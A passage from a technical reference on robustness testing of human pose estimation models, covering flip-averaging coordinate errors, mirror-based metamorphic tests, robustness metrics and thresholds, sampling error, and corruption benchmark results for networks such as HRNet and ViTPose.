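HRNet averages the heatmaps of a crop and its mirror image after flipping the second set back and swapping its maps for left and right joints. *The Devil is in the Details* (2019) found that the flipped result was off by a fraction of a heatmap cell in most leading models of the time.

The error comes from measuring an image's size in pixels when the software should measure the distance from the first pixel to the last, which is one less. A crop 192 pixels wide has a heatmap 48 cells wide, so the software divides positions by 4. For a keypoint at x = 100 in the crop:

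1. In the original crop, the keypoint belongs at 100 / 4 = 25 in the heatmap.
2. In the mirrored crop, it is at 191 − 100 = 91, which becomes 22.75 in the heatmap.
3. Flipping the heatmap back gives 47 − 22.75 = 24.25, which is 0.75 cells too far left.
4. The average of 25 and 24.25 is 24.625, an error of 0.375 cells.

The error is the same at every position. In the example photograph, where one cell covers 8 source pixels, it is 3 pixels. The error grows as the input shrinks, so at 128 × 96 it would be 6 pixels for the same person.

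Developers had noticed the problem and corrected it by trial and error. HRNet's code moves the flipped heatmap one cell to the right before averaging, which turns 24.25 into 25.25 and cuts the average error to 0.125 cells. The exact solution is to scale by 47/191 instead of 48/192, which puts the keypoint at 24.61 in both heatmaps.

*The Devil is in the Details* measured the effect on the smaller HRNet with a 256 × 192 input and COCO's validation images:

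| Method | AP |
|---|---|
| Original crop only | 74.5 |
| Plain averaging | 73.3 |
| Averaging after a one-cell shift | 75.6 |
| Averaging with exact scaling | 75.7 |

A shift of less than half a heatmap cell turns a gain of about one point into a loss of about the same size. Without averaging, the choice of scaling hardly matters (74.5 against 74.4), because the same factor converts the coordinates back. Ma and colleagues tested the paper's full set of corrections, which also changes how the software reads the heatmap's peak. With these corrections, the smaller HRNet gained 1.2 points on clean images and 0.9 on corrupted ones.

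### How averaging hides an asymmetry

Flip averaging makes a model pass the mirror test almost automatically. Let f(I) be the heatmaps for an image I, and let M stand for mirroring, including the swap of names. The averaged output is

g(I) = ½ · [f(I) + M f(M I)]

Mirroring twice changes nothing, so for the mirrored image

g(M I) = ½ · [f(M I) + M f(I)] = M g(I)

The output for the mirrored picture is therefore the exact mirror image of the output for the original, however asymmetric f is. For example, the network might place the left wrist correctly in the original crop, with confidence 0.9, but on the other wrist in the mirrored crop, with confidence 0.7. The averaged heatmap then has peaks of 0.45 and 0.35. The software picks the 0.45 peak in both pictures, so the test detects no error.

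The disagreement still lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.45, which is close to the 0.4 cut-off that some systems use. A tester can therefore look for asymmetry in the confidence scores, or switch off the averaging (`flip_test` in MMPose) and rerun the test. If the product will run without averaging, perhaps because averaging doubles the computation, only the test without it is relevant.

Coordinate errors can still show up in a mirror test with averaging on. In the example, plain averaging puts every keypoint 3 pixels too far left in both pictures. When the tester mirrors the second result back, its keypoints are 3 pixels too far right, so the two results are 6 pixels apart. If the horizontal gap has the same size and direction for every keypoint of a person, that suggests a fault in the arithmetic, not in the network.

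### What a mirror failure means

A mirrored picture has exactly the same pixels as the original, in a different order. Nothing is blurred, dimmed or cut off. If a model finds an elbow in one version and loses it in the other, the picture held enough information, and the cause is a left–right habit that the model learned or a fault in the surrounding software. (The tester should save the mirrored picture without lossy compression, so that this stays true.)

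Training on mirrored pictures doesn't remove such habits completely. Yang and Patras (2015), in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, tested two pose estimators that predate the current neural networks, both trained on original and mirrored pictures. On 1,000 sports photographs, one scored 55.6% of keypoints correct on the originals and 56.0% on the mirrored copies, and the other scored 61.6% and 61.4%. Although these scores were nearly equal, the models made different mistakes on the two versions. The two predictions for the same wrist were on average about 18% of the body's size apart for one model and 20% for the other.

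The mirror error also rose with the true error, with a correlation of about 0.7 on the sports photographs and 0.6 on two smaller datasets. Mirror failures are therefore most common on difficult pictures. When a wrist is behind someone's back, the image gives little evidence of its position, and a slight bias toward one side can determine the model's prediction. Both predictions may then be wrong, and a symmetrical model would be more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Inspecting a few failed pairs shows whether either prediction was right.

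Newer networks also mix up left and right. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (2026) studied models that match parts of objects between two photographs, such as the left eye of one animal with the left eye of another. Left–right swaps made up 32.0% of the errors of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and 25.9% of those of MARCO, a newer matching model. The test focuses on cases where the correct part is on opposite sides of the two pictures, so a model that relies on position picks the wrong one. Pose estimation is a different task, but a pose network could also learn to rely on position.

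To check whether a failure is a left–right mix-up, a tester can swap the left and right names in the prediction and measure the error again. *BodyBridge* (2026), which is about making simulated pedestrians and other road users look real, does this by measuring error against the simulator's known joint positions. It separates a full-body flip, where the model reverses the whole person, from a switch, where a single pair, such as the wrists, is wrong as named but correct after the swap. It also has a category for left and right predictions that land in the same place. In a metamorphic test, the tester can use the expected keypoints instead of the simulator's. If nearly every picture shows a full-body flip, the tester has probably forgotten to swap the left and right names after mirroring.

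### Video calls, left-handed signers and vertical mirrors

Duran and colleagues tested left–right mirroring because video calls can mirror the picture and some signers are left-handed. A mirrored recording of a right-handed signer is a rough substitute for footage of a left-handed one, which may be scarce. Hand keypoints matter most for this use, and they were less stable than body keypoints. At a threshold of 0.2, the mirror rule alone flagged 16% of the frames for the left hand and 18% for the right.

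If an exercise app asks for the left arm and the camera feed is mirrored, even a perfect model reports the right arm, because the person's left arm looks like a right arm in the image. Sample code for MediaPipe Hands, printed in Computer Vision News (2022), flips each photograph before processing it so that the left and right labels are correct. Leaving out that step would reverse the labels on both the original and the mirrored copy, so a metamorphic test, which only compares the two results, would still pass. Testing one photograph of a known left hand is enough to find the problem.

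Vertical mirroring turns people upside down, and pose estimators probably fail on these images more because of the orientation than because they confuse left and right. The flip also swaps the left and right keypoint labels, which is easy to forget because nothing moves sideways.

| Mirror | Expected position | Swap the names? |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right | (W − 1 − x, y) | Yes |
| Top–bottom | (x, H − 1 − y) | Yes |
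| Both | (W − 1 − x, H − 1 − y) | No |

H is the height of the image in pixels. Top–bottom mirror images rarely occur naturally, with reflections in water being one example, so most applications can leave this rule out. If a suite includes it, its score belongs with the 180° rotation, not the left–right mirror.

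## Scoring a test run, with and without labels

A test run produces thousands of sets of keypoints, which the tester has to reduce to a few usable numbers. These are usually averages of AP or PCKh if the images have human labels, and counts of violations if they don't. Both depend on the tester's choices, and a weak model can score well on either.

### The order of a run

1. Run the model twice on the unchanged images, after passing them through the same software as the altered ones. Any difference between the two runs is noise that will also affect the later results.
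2. Check the keypoint mapping without the model. The white-pixel check works here too, with several coloured dots on a frame that isn't square. A gap of more than about a pixel between a dot's centre and the position from the formula means there is a bug.
3. Transform the test images.
4. Run the model on them and store every coordinate and confidence score, not just a pass or fail, so that a change of threshold doesn't require another run.
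5. Compare each predicted keypoint with the human label or, in a metamorphic test, with the position that the relation gives.
6. Combine the errors over keypoints, then over images, then over transformations.

*GeMTest* (Speth and Pretschner) describes a Python framework that can handle much of this. The tester writes one function for the transformation, one for the relation and one that calls the model. The framework turns each image into a separate test for pytest, a widely used Python testing tool. It can also send images to a neural network in batches, which saves time.

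MediaPipe passed the control in single-image mode, but other set-ups may not. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, point out that calculations on graphics processors can vary between runs even with fixed random seeds. They were testing network training, which involves far more randomness than running a finished pose estimator, and they handled the variation by training several copies and comparing the groups of results statistically. For a finished estimator, repeating the control several times and setting the error threshold well above the largest difference is usually enough. In video mode, the tester should also restart the model before each image, because the model may use keypoints from the previous image.

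A labelled run has another control, the clean score, which the tester can compare with published scores. Wang and colleagues got 74.4 AP for the smaller HRNet and Ma and colleagues got 74.9, so a difference of half a point is normal. If the score is several points too low, the tester should fix the set-up before testing any transformations.

### Averages over corruptions

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) comes from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), and Wang and colleagues adopted it for pose. It averages the score over the severity levels of each corruption, then over the corruptions:

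mPC = (1/C) · Σ_c (1/S) · Σ_s AP(c, s)

Here C is the number of corruptions, S is the number of severity levels, and AP(c, s) is the score for corruption c at severity s. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this average by the clean score:

rPC = mPC / AP(clean)

Testing a model on Wang and colleagues' 15 corruptions at five levels each gives 75 AP scores. For the smaller HRNet with a 256 × 192 input, these scores average 53.0. Its clean AP is 74.4, so its rPC, the share of the clean score it keeps, is 53.0 / 74.4 = 71%.

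Ma and colleagues use mean relative robustness (mRR), which looks different. For each corruption and severity, they compute

1 − (AP(clean) − AP(c, s)) / AP(clean)

and then average the results. The expression simplifies to AP(c, s) / AP(clean), so mRR is the same quantity as rPC. The smaller HRNet's mRR is 56.3 / 74.9 = 75%, higher than its rPC only because the two groups chose different corruptions and got slightly different clean scores.

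The ratio also depends on which accuracy score is used. On MPII, where PCKh replaces AP, the same network has an rPC of 89%. This doesn't mean the network is more robust on MPII, because PCKh ignores many of the small shifts that lower AP.

Averaging over severity levels can hide a sharp drop in score. A model that scores 70, 65, 55, 40 and 20 at the five levels has the same average as one that scores 50 at every level. The first would be better for slightly poor footage and the second for very poor footage, so it helps to report the score at each level as well.

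### When a ratio rewards a weak model

A model with a clean AP of 10 that still scores 10 on damaged images would have an rPC of 100%, though nobody would want to use it. Real results show a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues ran the larger HRNet at several input sizes:

| Input | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 96 | 68.6 | 49.3 | 71.8% |
| 384 × 288 | 76.3 | 54.2 | 71.1% |

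The small input scores 7.7 points lower than the large one on clean images and 4.9 points lower on damaged ones, yet it has the higher ratio of damaged to clean score. Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them also favors the small input, because its score drops by 19.3 points and the large one's by 22.1.

The ratio can also make a dataset look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues tested SimpleBaseline with ResNet-50 on COCO and on OCHuman, a dataset of heavily overlapping people. The model's mRR was 73% on COCO and 91% on OCHuman, although its clean AP was 71.8 on COCO and only 54.8 on OCHuman. It had already failed on many of the overlapping people in the clean images, so there were fewer correct predictions for corruption to spoil.

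For choosing a model to use on poor footage, mPC is the better score because it measures performance on such footage. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) argues for the ratio, correctly noting that a model with a higher mPC may still deteriorate faster than one with a lower mPC. The ratio is more useful when the clean scores are nearly equal, for example before and after a change in training. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* ranks models by mPC and requires the clean score and rPC alongside it, a sensible rule for pose tests too.

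Another option is to compare every model with the same reference. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark on sensor failures, divides each model's error by that of a naive predictor that always outputs the mean. For pose, the naive predictor could be an average skeleton scaled to fit each person's box. Its AP would be close to zero, so the comparison would work better with pixel distances. The paper also reports an rPC, but its version is a ratio of errors, so lower is better.

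### The label-free error

The error in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* replaces the human label with a prediction from the original image. If the model finds a person in both images, the error is

error = median over i of |qᵢ − T(pᵢ)| / w

Here pᵢ is keypoint i in the original image, T(pᵢ) is its expected position under the relation, qᵢ is the model's keypoint in the transformed image and w is the person's shoulder width. For the face, w is the distance between the irises. For a hand, it is the distance from the wrist to the first joint of the middle finger. If the model finds a person in only one of the two images, the error is infinite, and if it finds nobody in either, the error is 0. A pair passes if its error is below the threshold.

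Suppose that the shoulders are 120 pixels apart and the test compares five keypoints:

| Keypoint | Distance from expected position | Divided by shoulder width |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 6 px | 0.05 |
| Left shoulder | 10 px | 0.08 |
| Right shoulder | 12 px | 0.10 |
| Right elbow | 40 px | 0.33 |
| Right wrist | 90 px | 0.75 |

The median is 0.10 and the mean is 0.26, so with a threshold of 0.2 the pair passes on the median and fails on the mean. Duran and colleagues chose the median because many applications still work when one keypoint is far off. An app that counts people sitting down would probably tolerate this wrist error, but a sign language system wouldn't.

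The more keypoints a model has, the more of them can be badly wrong while the median error stays within the threshold. MediaPipe's body model has 33, so 16 of them can be anywhere. The elbows, wrists and hands account for only ten, so the median can pass even if all ten are wrong. To catch errors in the arms, a tester can compute a separate error for them or report the share of keypoints within the threshold, which is three out of five in the example.

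Dividing errors by shoulder width causes another problem, because the width shrinks in the image as a person turns away from the camera. Shoulders that are 120 pixels apart when the person faces the camera are about 60 pixels apart after a 60° turn, so a 12-pixel error rises from 0.10 to 0.20. In profile, the width approaches zero and almost any error becomes a violation. Yang and Patras divided their mirror error by body size, which is less sensitive to the direction the person faces.

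Pictures of several people need a matching step before scoring. MediaPipe Holistic returns only one person per image. If it picks a different person after the transformation, every keypoint moves, even if both poses are correct. If a model returns everyone, the tester can pair each expected pose with the nearest predicted one and count any expected pose left unpaired as a lost detection.

### Choosing the threshold

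A threshold of 0.2 allows a median error of 24 pixels in the example, or 8 cm on a person with shoulders 40 cm apart. A threshold of 0.05 allows 2 cm, and 0.01 allows 4 mm, or 1.2 pixels. A limit that small mostly detects rounding error, because one heatmap cell covered 8 pixels of the example photograph.

The threshold strongly affects the result. For sign language frames and the restricted set, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the share of failing frames from 61% to 25%. Duran and colleagues had no particular application in mind, so they reported results at 11 thresholds. A tester with an application in mind can base the threshold on the error it tolerates. If an exercise app needs to place a wrist within 4 cm, the threshold is 0.1, as long as this is well above the noise in the control.

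Infinite errors exceed any threshold, so lost detections are better reported separately. Pairs in which the model finds nobody in either image have zero error, so a model that never finds anyone would have a perfect score. Suppose a model finds nobody in either image for 300 of 1,000 pairs made from photographs of people, and 140 of the other 700 pairs fail. The violation rate is 14% of all pairs, but 20% of the pairs in which the model found someone.

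### What a metamorphic test cannot see

A program that always returns the same skeleton, upright in the middle of the frame and facing the camera, would pass every brightness, blur and resolution test with an error of 0. It would also pass the left–right mirror test if the skeleton is symmetrical, and every stretch test if its coordinates are fractions of the frame. Of the transformations in this reference, only rotation and upside-down mirroring would expose it.

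Real models aren't that bad, but they can make the same mistake on both images. Of the 835 film stills that Duran and colleagues tested, 12.6% passed the mirror rule despite an error of at least 0.2 against the human labels. Speth and Pretschner call a relation a pseudo-oracle because it shows only whether outputs are potentially correct. Hand-labelling even 100 of the original images would reveal a model that is consistently wrong, and would take much less work than labelling the whole set.

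### Counting failures over many rules

Duran and colleagues' count of images that violate any rule can only grow as they add rules. If each rule failed on 2% of images independently of the others, the share of images with at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n rules:

| Rules | Images with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 19 | 32% |
| 122 | 91% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. Real rules often fail on the same images, so the total usually grows more slowly than this as rules are added. On the film stills at a threshold of 0.2, 43% of images failed when tested with two rules (greyscale and the left–right mirror), and 99.4% failed with the restricted set of 19.

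Duran and colleagues defend this method because one violation is enough to show a problem that matters to engineers. That makes sense for finding bugs, but the total is a poor measure of how serious they are. With all 122 rules, every sign language frame failed, but 79% of the frames broke only two, three or four of them. The two upside-down mirrors probably account for many of these violations.

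To compare models, it is better to report the failure rate for each rule and then average the rates within each type of transformation. Otherwise, MET-POSE's 28 bilateral filters would count 28 times as much as its greyscale rule. Two models' totals are comparable only if both models ran on the same suite and images.

### Detector failure or keypoint failure

With a top-down model, a tester can change where the person boxes come from separately from where the pixels come from:

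| Boxes from | Pixels from | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | Clean performance |
| Original image | Transformed image | Effect on the keypoint network |
| Transformed image | Original image | Effect on the detector |
| Transformed image | Transformed image | Effect on the whole system |

For a geometric transformation, the boxes have to move with the picture.

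In 2025, *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* compared corrupting only the crop with corrupting the whole image, using three methods that detect an object and then estimate its position and orientation. The table shows how much each method's score fell on average over eight corruptions. The score is the share of objects whose estimated orientation is within 10° of the true one and whose estimated position is off by less than half the object's size.

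| Method | Only the crop damaged | Whole image damaged |
|---|---|---|
| OLD-Net | −23.8% | −41.3% |
| DMSR | −10.4% | −22.1% |
| LaPose | −16.6% | −27.7% |

Damage to the detector's input thus accounted for 40% to 53% of the total loss. Training only the pose network on damaged images would not reduce that part.

Damaging only the crop differs slightly from damaging the whole photograph. Zoom blur would spread from the centre of the crop instead of the photograph's, and a contrast change would use the crop's mean brightness. To avoid this, the tester can transform the whole photograph and cut out the crops using the boxes from the original.

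Wang and colleagues gave every top-down model the boxes that Sun and colleagues had used for HRNet. Those boxes presumably came from clean images, so the scores leave out detector failures caused by the corruptions. With human-labelled boxes, the smaller HRNet's clean AP rose from 74.4 to 76.6 but its mPC rose only from 53.0 to 53.3, so its rPC fell from 71.3% to 69.6%. Two rPC figures are therefore comparable only if the boxes came from the same source.

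Some packaged systems, such as MediaPipe, don't let the tester supply bounding boxes. The tester can then count lost detections to estimate how many failures come from the detector. This estimate is rough because the software can also discard a person when the keypoint network's confidence is low.

### Sampling error

A failure rate measured on a sample of images is only an estimate. For a rate p on n independent images, the 95% margin is about

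1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The mirror rule flagged 15.5% of the 835 film stills, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.155 × 0.845 / 835) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points either way.

Comparing two models by checking whether their margins overlap wastes information if both ran on the same images. Suppose model A fails on 130 of the 835 images and model B on 110, which is 15.6% and 13.2%. The margins overlap, but the images on which only one model fails may still separate them:

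| Fail on both | Only A fails | Only B fails | Chance of a gap this large if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 110 | 90 | 18% |

Both rows have the same totals. In the top row, A did worse on 30 of the 40 images where the models differed, which is unlikely to be chance. In the bottom row, a split of 110 to 90 could easily be chance. McNemar's test makes this calculation by treating each disagreement as a coin toss.

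AP has no such simple formula, but the tester can use a paired bootstrap instead. The tester draws 5,000 images at random from the 5,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the AP of both models on that draw. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences between the two APs gives the range.

All of this assumes the images are independent, which video frames aren't. With 55,775 independent frames, the margin on a rate of 15.5% would be 0.3 percentage points. If the frames came from 500 clips and all the frames in a clip passed or failed together, it would be 3.2 points. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026), a study of classifiers that use landmarks detected in images, computes its scores per participant so that people with many images don't count more than others. For pose videos, the bootstrap should likewise resample whole people or clips. Degraded copies of the same images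 don't enlarge the sample either. Wang and colleagues' 375,000 COCO images show only 5,000 scenes, and *Beyond Landmark Extraction* does not treat its corruption settings as independent replications.

Testing many rules also produces false alarms. If two equally good models are compared on all 122 rules, and the tester accepts any difference that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about six rules will seem to show a real difference where none exists. A simple and strict correction is to divide the 5% by the number of rules, which lowers the limit to 0.04%.

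## Results from labelled corruption benchmarks

In both large labelled benchmarks, blur lowers scores on COCO the most and brightening lowers them the least. But the order changes on other datasets, and most published scores are for models from 2022 or earlier.

### Fifteen corruptions on COCO and MPII

Wang and colleagues tested networks trained only on clean photographs, mostly using the weights the developers had released. The table shows their results for the smaller HRNet, averaged over the five severity levels. Scores are AP for COCO and PCKh for MPII.

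| Corruption | COCO | Points lost | MPII | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | – | 90.3 | – |
| Brightness | 70.3 | 4.1 | 88.5 | 1.8 |
| Fog | 65.2 | 9.2 | 86.1 | 4.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 60.5 | 13.9 | 89.5 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 59.4 | 15.0 | 89.5 | 0.8 |
| Frost | 59.1 | 15.3 | 78.6 | 11.7 |
| JPEG compression | 56.9 | 17.5 | 88.7 | 1.6 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 16.5 |
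| Shot noise | 54.2 | 20.2 | 74.1 | 16.2 |
| Low contrast | 54.1 | 20.3 | 74.5 | 15.8 |
| Impulse noise | 52.6 | 21.8 | 72.4 | 17.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.3 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 18.8 |
| Defocus blur | 46.9 | 27.5 | 86.0 | 4.3 |
| Glass blur | 46.3 | 28.1 | 87.0 | 3.3 |
| Motion blur | 43.5 | 30.9 | 85.3 | 5.0 |
| Zoom blur | 19.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 34.3 |

The four blurs are the four worst corruptions on COCO. Zoom blur is by far the worst, although part of its drop in score may come from the doubtful labels discussed in the section on blur.

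On MPII, zoom blur is still the most damaging corruption, but motion blur lowers the score by only 5 points. SimpleBaseline with ResNet-50 shows the same pattern. Its PCKh falls from 88.5 on clean images to 86.6 with brightening, 83.6 with motion blur, 69.1 with low contrast and 53.7 with zoom blur. The drop from low contrast is about four times the drop from motion blur.

HRNet loses 16 points to low contrast on MPII and 20 on COCO. Low contrast still ranks higher among the harmful corruptions on MPII because the losses from the others shrink much more.

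### Why motion blur hardly matters on MPII

One possible reason is that people in MPII cover more pixels. COCO's photographs are at most 640 pixels on the longer side, while many of MPII's are 1280 × 720 or larger. The motion blur has a fixed length in pixels, so it affects a smaller fraction of a larger body. Zoom blur grows with the picture, so a larger picture does not reduce its effect, which fits the results.

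The other possible reason is that PCKh doesn't penalize small drifts in the predicted joints. Elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression probably cause many such drifts, and each lowers the MPII score by less than 2 points. Noise and low contrast still lower it by about four fifths as much as they lower the COCO score, perhaps because they make the network miss a limb completely, which any metric would penalize.

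Both reasons predict much the same table, so it can't separate them. Wang and colleagues' results on OCHuman, the dataset of heavily overlapping people, help because its score is AP, as on COCO. They tested PifPaf, a bottom-up estimator, with a ResNet-101 network on both datasets:

| Corruption | COCO | Share kept | OCHuman | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | – | 39.6 | – |
| Brightness | 62.0 | 91% | 38.8 | 98% |
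| Low contrast | 42.4 | 62% | 34.8 | 88% |
| Motion blur | 31.6 | 46% | 36.3 | 92% |
| Zoom blur | 11.2 | 16% | 20.2 | 51% |

Motion blur is the second-worst corruption for this model on COCO, but on OCHuman ten of the other 14 corruptions are worse. The ranking can therefore change without a looser score, so PCKh can't fully explain the ranking on MPII.

The OCHuman results don't prove that body size is the cause either, because the people a model finds there may be the easy ones. A cleaner test would rescore the stored MPII predictions with a tolerance such as 10% of the head length instead of 50%, and split the COCO results by the person's height. If motion blur became a serious problem on MPII under the stricter tolerance, the looser scoring would be the main reason it looks mild there now.

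For a tester, the type of footage matters more than why the two rankings differ. MPII is probably the better guide for a fixed camera with one person filling the frame, as in an exercise app, and noise and low contrast deserve the most attention there. COCO's ranking is more suitable for small figures in a wide view.

### Sixty models on ten corruptions

The 60 models in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues (2024) come from 15 methods. The table compares the COCO results of SimpleBaseline (ResNet-50) and ViTPose-H, the largest transformer they tested. The percentages are shares of the AP on clean images.

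| Corruption | SimpleBaseline, ResNet-50 | ViTPose-H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Brightness | 66.7 (93%) | 76.6 (97%) |
| Black masks | 59.1 (82%) | 66.9 (85%) |
| Fewer colours | 57.7 (80%) | 69.5 (88%) |
| Pixelation | 56.2 (78%) | 69.2 (88%) |
| JPEG compression | 53.2 (74%) | 67.0 (85%) |
| Darkness | 48.6 (68%) | 59.8 (76%) |
| Low contrast | 48.3 (67%) | 64.5 (82%) |
| Impulse noise | 47.3 (66%) | 65.5 (83%) |
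| Gaussian noise | 46.9 (65%) | 64.7 (82%) |
| Motion blur | 39.2 (55%) | 46.4 (59%) |
| Average of the ten | 52.3 (73%) | 65.0 (82%) |

The larger model handles noise and low contrast much better, but motion blur only slightly better. Using a larger model is therefore a poor way to deal with blurred footage, and a shorter exposure would probably help more.

The paper lists motion blur and contrast as the worst corruptions in its summary, but motion blur, Gaussian noise and impulse noise in its detailed analysis. The published scores for the 46 models tested on COCO support the detailed analysis. Their average AP is 40.4 with motion blur, 47.9 with Gaussian noise, 48.5 with impulse noise, 49.9 with darkness and 51.4 with low contrast, which makes low contrast the fifth worst.

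The summary may have combined results for people and animals. Ma and colleagues report that low contrast lowers accuracy the most on AP10K, a dataset of 54 animal species. Results for animals and people also differ under compression and colour loss, where SimpleBaseline with ResNet-50 keeps 87% of its clean score on animals and 78% on people. They suggest that plain fur and skin lose little when a picture loses colour and fine detail.

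Wang and colleagues concluded that top-down and bottom-up models react similarly to the corruptions. The newer scores are mostly consistent with this, except for JPEG compression. HigherHRNet, a bottom-up model built on the smaller HRNet, keeps 53% of its clean AP under compression, while the top-down HRNet keeps 75%. Compression is the second-worst corruption for HigherHRNet, just behind motion blur.

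Bottom-up models also keep less of their score overall, about 65% compared with 75% for a top-down model built on the same network. The comparison is probably unfair to bottom-up models because they have to find people in the corrupted image, whereas the top-down models seem to have received person boxes from the clean one.

### What made models sturdier

The largest ViTPose scores 4.9 AP points higher than the smallest on clean images and 8.3 points higher on average over corruptions. Ma and colleagues credit the transformer design, and say that both ViTPose and HRFormer, another transformer, consistently beat convolutional networks such as HRNet and ResNet. Their table doesn't support this for HRFormer, whose larger version keeps 75.2% of its clean score under corruption, the same as the smaller HRNet and less than the larger one.

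Pre-training, the general training that a network gets before it learns pose, may affect robustness to corruption more than the network's design does. *SDPose* is built on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and includes a comparison with the same network trained from scratch. Without pre-training, AP was 6.4 points lower on clean COCO images and 10.8 points lower on copies in the style of Monet. The experiment didn't cover blur or noise, so it is only indirect evidence about corruption.

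Ma and colleagues trained ViTPose-B, the second-smallest version, on three more human pose datasets besides COCO. The extra data raised its clean AP by 1.8 points and its average AP under corruption by 1.4, but the share of clean AP it kept under corruption stayed at 78.6%.

In their summary, Ma and colleagues list post-processing, the step that reads joint positions from the heatmap, among the factors that significantly enhance robustness. They tested two methods, the corrections from *The Devil is in the Details* and the peak estimate from *Distribution-Aware Coordinate Representation*. The corrections raised the smaller HRNet's AP under corruption by 0.9 points, as noted under mirroring, and the peak estimate raised it by 0.7. The smaller HRNet's mRR, the ratio the paper uses to measure robustness, barely moved from 75.2%, and the larger HRNet's fell by about 0.2 points. Post-processing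 is worth using because it improves accuracy on corrupted images, but it raises the clean score at least as much, so the claim of greater robustness does not hold for mRR.

**Adversarial mixing.** Wang and colleagues' training method, AdvMix, works in four steps:

1. Make two altered copies of a training photograph, one with a regular grid of hidden squares and one with edits from an automatically chosen set.
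2. Let a second network, the generator, assign a weight to every pixel of the original and the two copies, and blend the three pictures accordingly.
3. Train the pose network to reduce its error on the blend, and the generator to increase that error.
4. Also train the pose network to match, on the clean photograph, the output of a frozen copy of itself that learned only from clean data. This part gets 10% of the weight in the training objective.

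The generator and the frozen copy are no longer needed after training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

| Model | Dataset | Clean score | Average under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet, smaller | COCO | 67.1 → 68.3 | 39.9 → 45.4 |
| HRNet, smaller | COCO | 74.4 → 74.7 | 53.0 → 55.5 |
| HRNet, larger | COCO | 75.1 → 75.4 | 53.7 → 57.1 |
| HRNet, smaller | MPII | 90.3 → 90.5 | 80.1 → 83.9 |

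The bottom-up model gained the most. Part of the benefit comes just from altering the training images. In a comparison using human-labelled boxes, the smaller HRNet averaged 53.3 under corruption without these changes, 54.2 with equal blending weights, 54.8 with hidden squares alone and 55.9 with the full method.

However, AdvMix didn't solve the worst problems. In the same comparison, scores rose by 4.4 points under JPEG compression and 3.6 under Gaussian noise, but by only 0.8 under motion blur, and they fell by 0.6 under zoom blur.

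**Random changes in training.** Ma and colleagues retrained ViTPose-B with the random lighting changes covered under brightness, with each of three other sets of random changes, and with all four sets together. The table gives AP.

| Changes added in training | Clean | All corruptions | Blur and noise | Lighting | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Blur and noise | 75.8 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
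| Compression and colour | 76.1 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Lighting | 75.8 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Masks | 75.8 | 60.5 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| All four | 75.8 | 62.5 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

Training with masks helped mainly against masks, but training with blur and noise helped no more against blur and noise than training with colour or lighting changes did. The paper's text gives a rise from 59.5 to 60.2 for motion blur, but in its table these figures are the averages over all ten corruptions.

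All four sets together added 3.0 points without lowering the score on clean images. Moving up one size to ViTPose-L added 4.3 points, but the larger network needs more computation every time it runs.

### Training on the test corruptions

Several of the random changes in that table, including motion blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, are also in the test. The 3-point gain may therefore overstate how well the retrained model would handle types of damage that were not in its training.

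Wang and colleagues measured this effect directly. They trained the smaller HRNet on four of their 15 test corruptions, one from each category: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, snow and low contrast. The average under corruption rose from 53.3 to 56.2, slightly more than AdvMix achieved. But the gains were very uneven:

| Corruptions | Average change in AP |
|---|---|
| The four used in training | +7.4 |
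| Shot and impulse noise, which resemble Gaussian noise | +6.7 |
| The other nine | 0.0 |

Among those nine corruptions, results improved by 2.1 points on glass blur and worsened by 4.9 points on JPEG compression. Clean AP fell from 76.6 to 75.4. Judged by the average alone, this model looks better than the AdvMix model, even though the AdvMix model improved on 14 of the 15 corruptions and on clean images.

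To avoid the problem with AdvMix, Wang and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness edits from the automatic set. A team that wants to train on corrupted images can similarly keep whole families of corruption out of training. Holding back only shot noise while training on Gaussian noise isn't enough, as the table shows. If the product has to handle motion blur, training on it is still sensible. Synthetic motion blur then no longer gives an independent test, but real blurred recordings with hand labels would.

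### Scores for models from 2024 to 2026

Corruption scores for newer models are scarce. The main source is *SDPose* (2025), which compares its model with Sapiens, a 2024 family of large networks for analysing pictures of people. All three models in the table use 1024 × 768 inputs. The versions with 133 keypoints also cover the feet, face and hands.

| Model | Keypoints | Clean AP | AP under corruption | Share kept |
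|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens-1B | 17 | 82.1 | 68.6 | 84% |
| Sapiens-2B | 17 | 82.2 | 70.3 | 86% |
| *SDPose* | 17 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 86% |
| Sapiens-1B | 133 | 72.7 | 48.4 | 67% |
| Sapiens-2B | 133 | 74.4 | 52.8 | 71% |
| *SDPose* | 133 | 72.8 | 54.3 | 75% |

The paper's claim that its own model performs best under corruption is true for 133 keypoints, but with 17 keypoints Sapiens-2B is 0.2 points ahead in AP, which is too little to matter.

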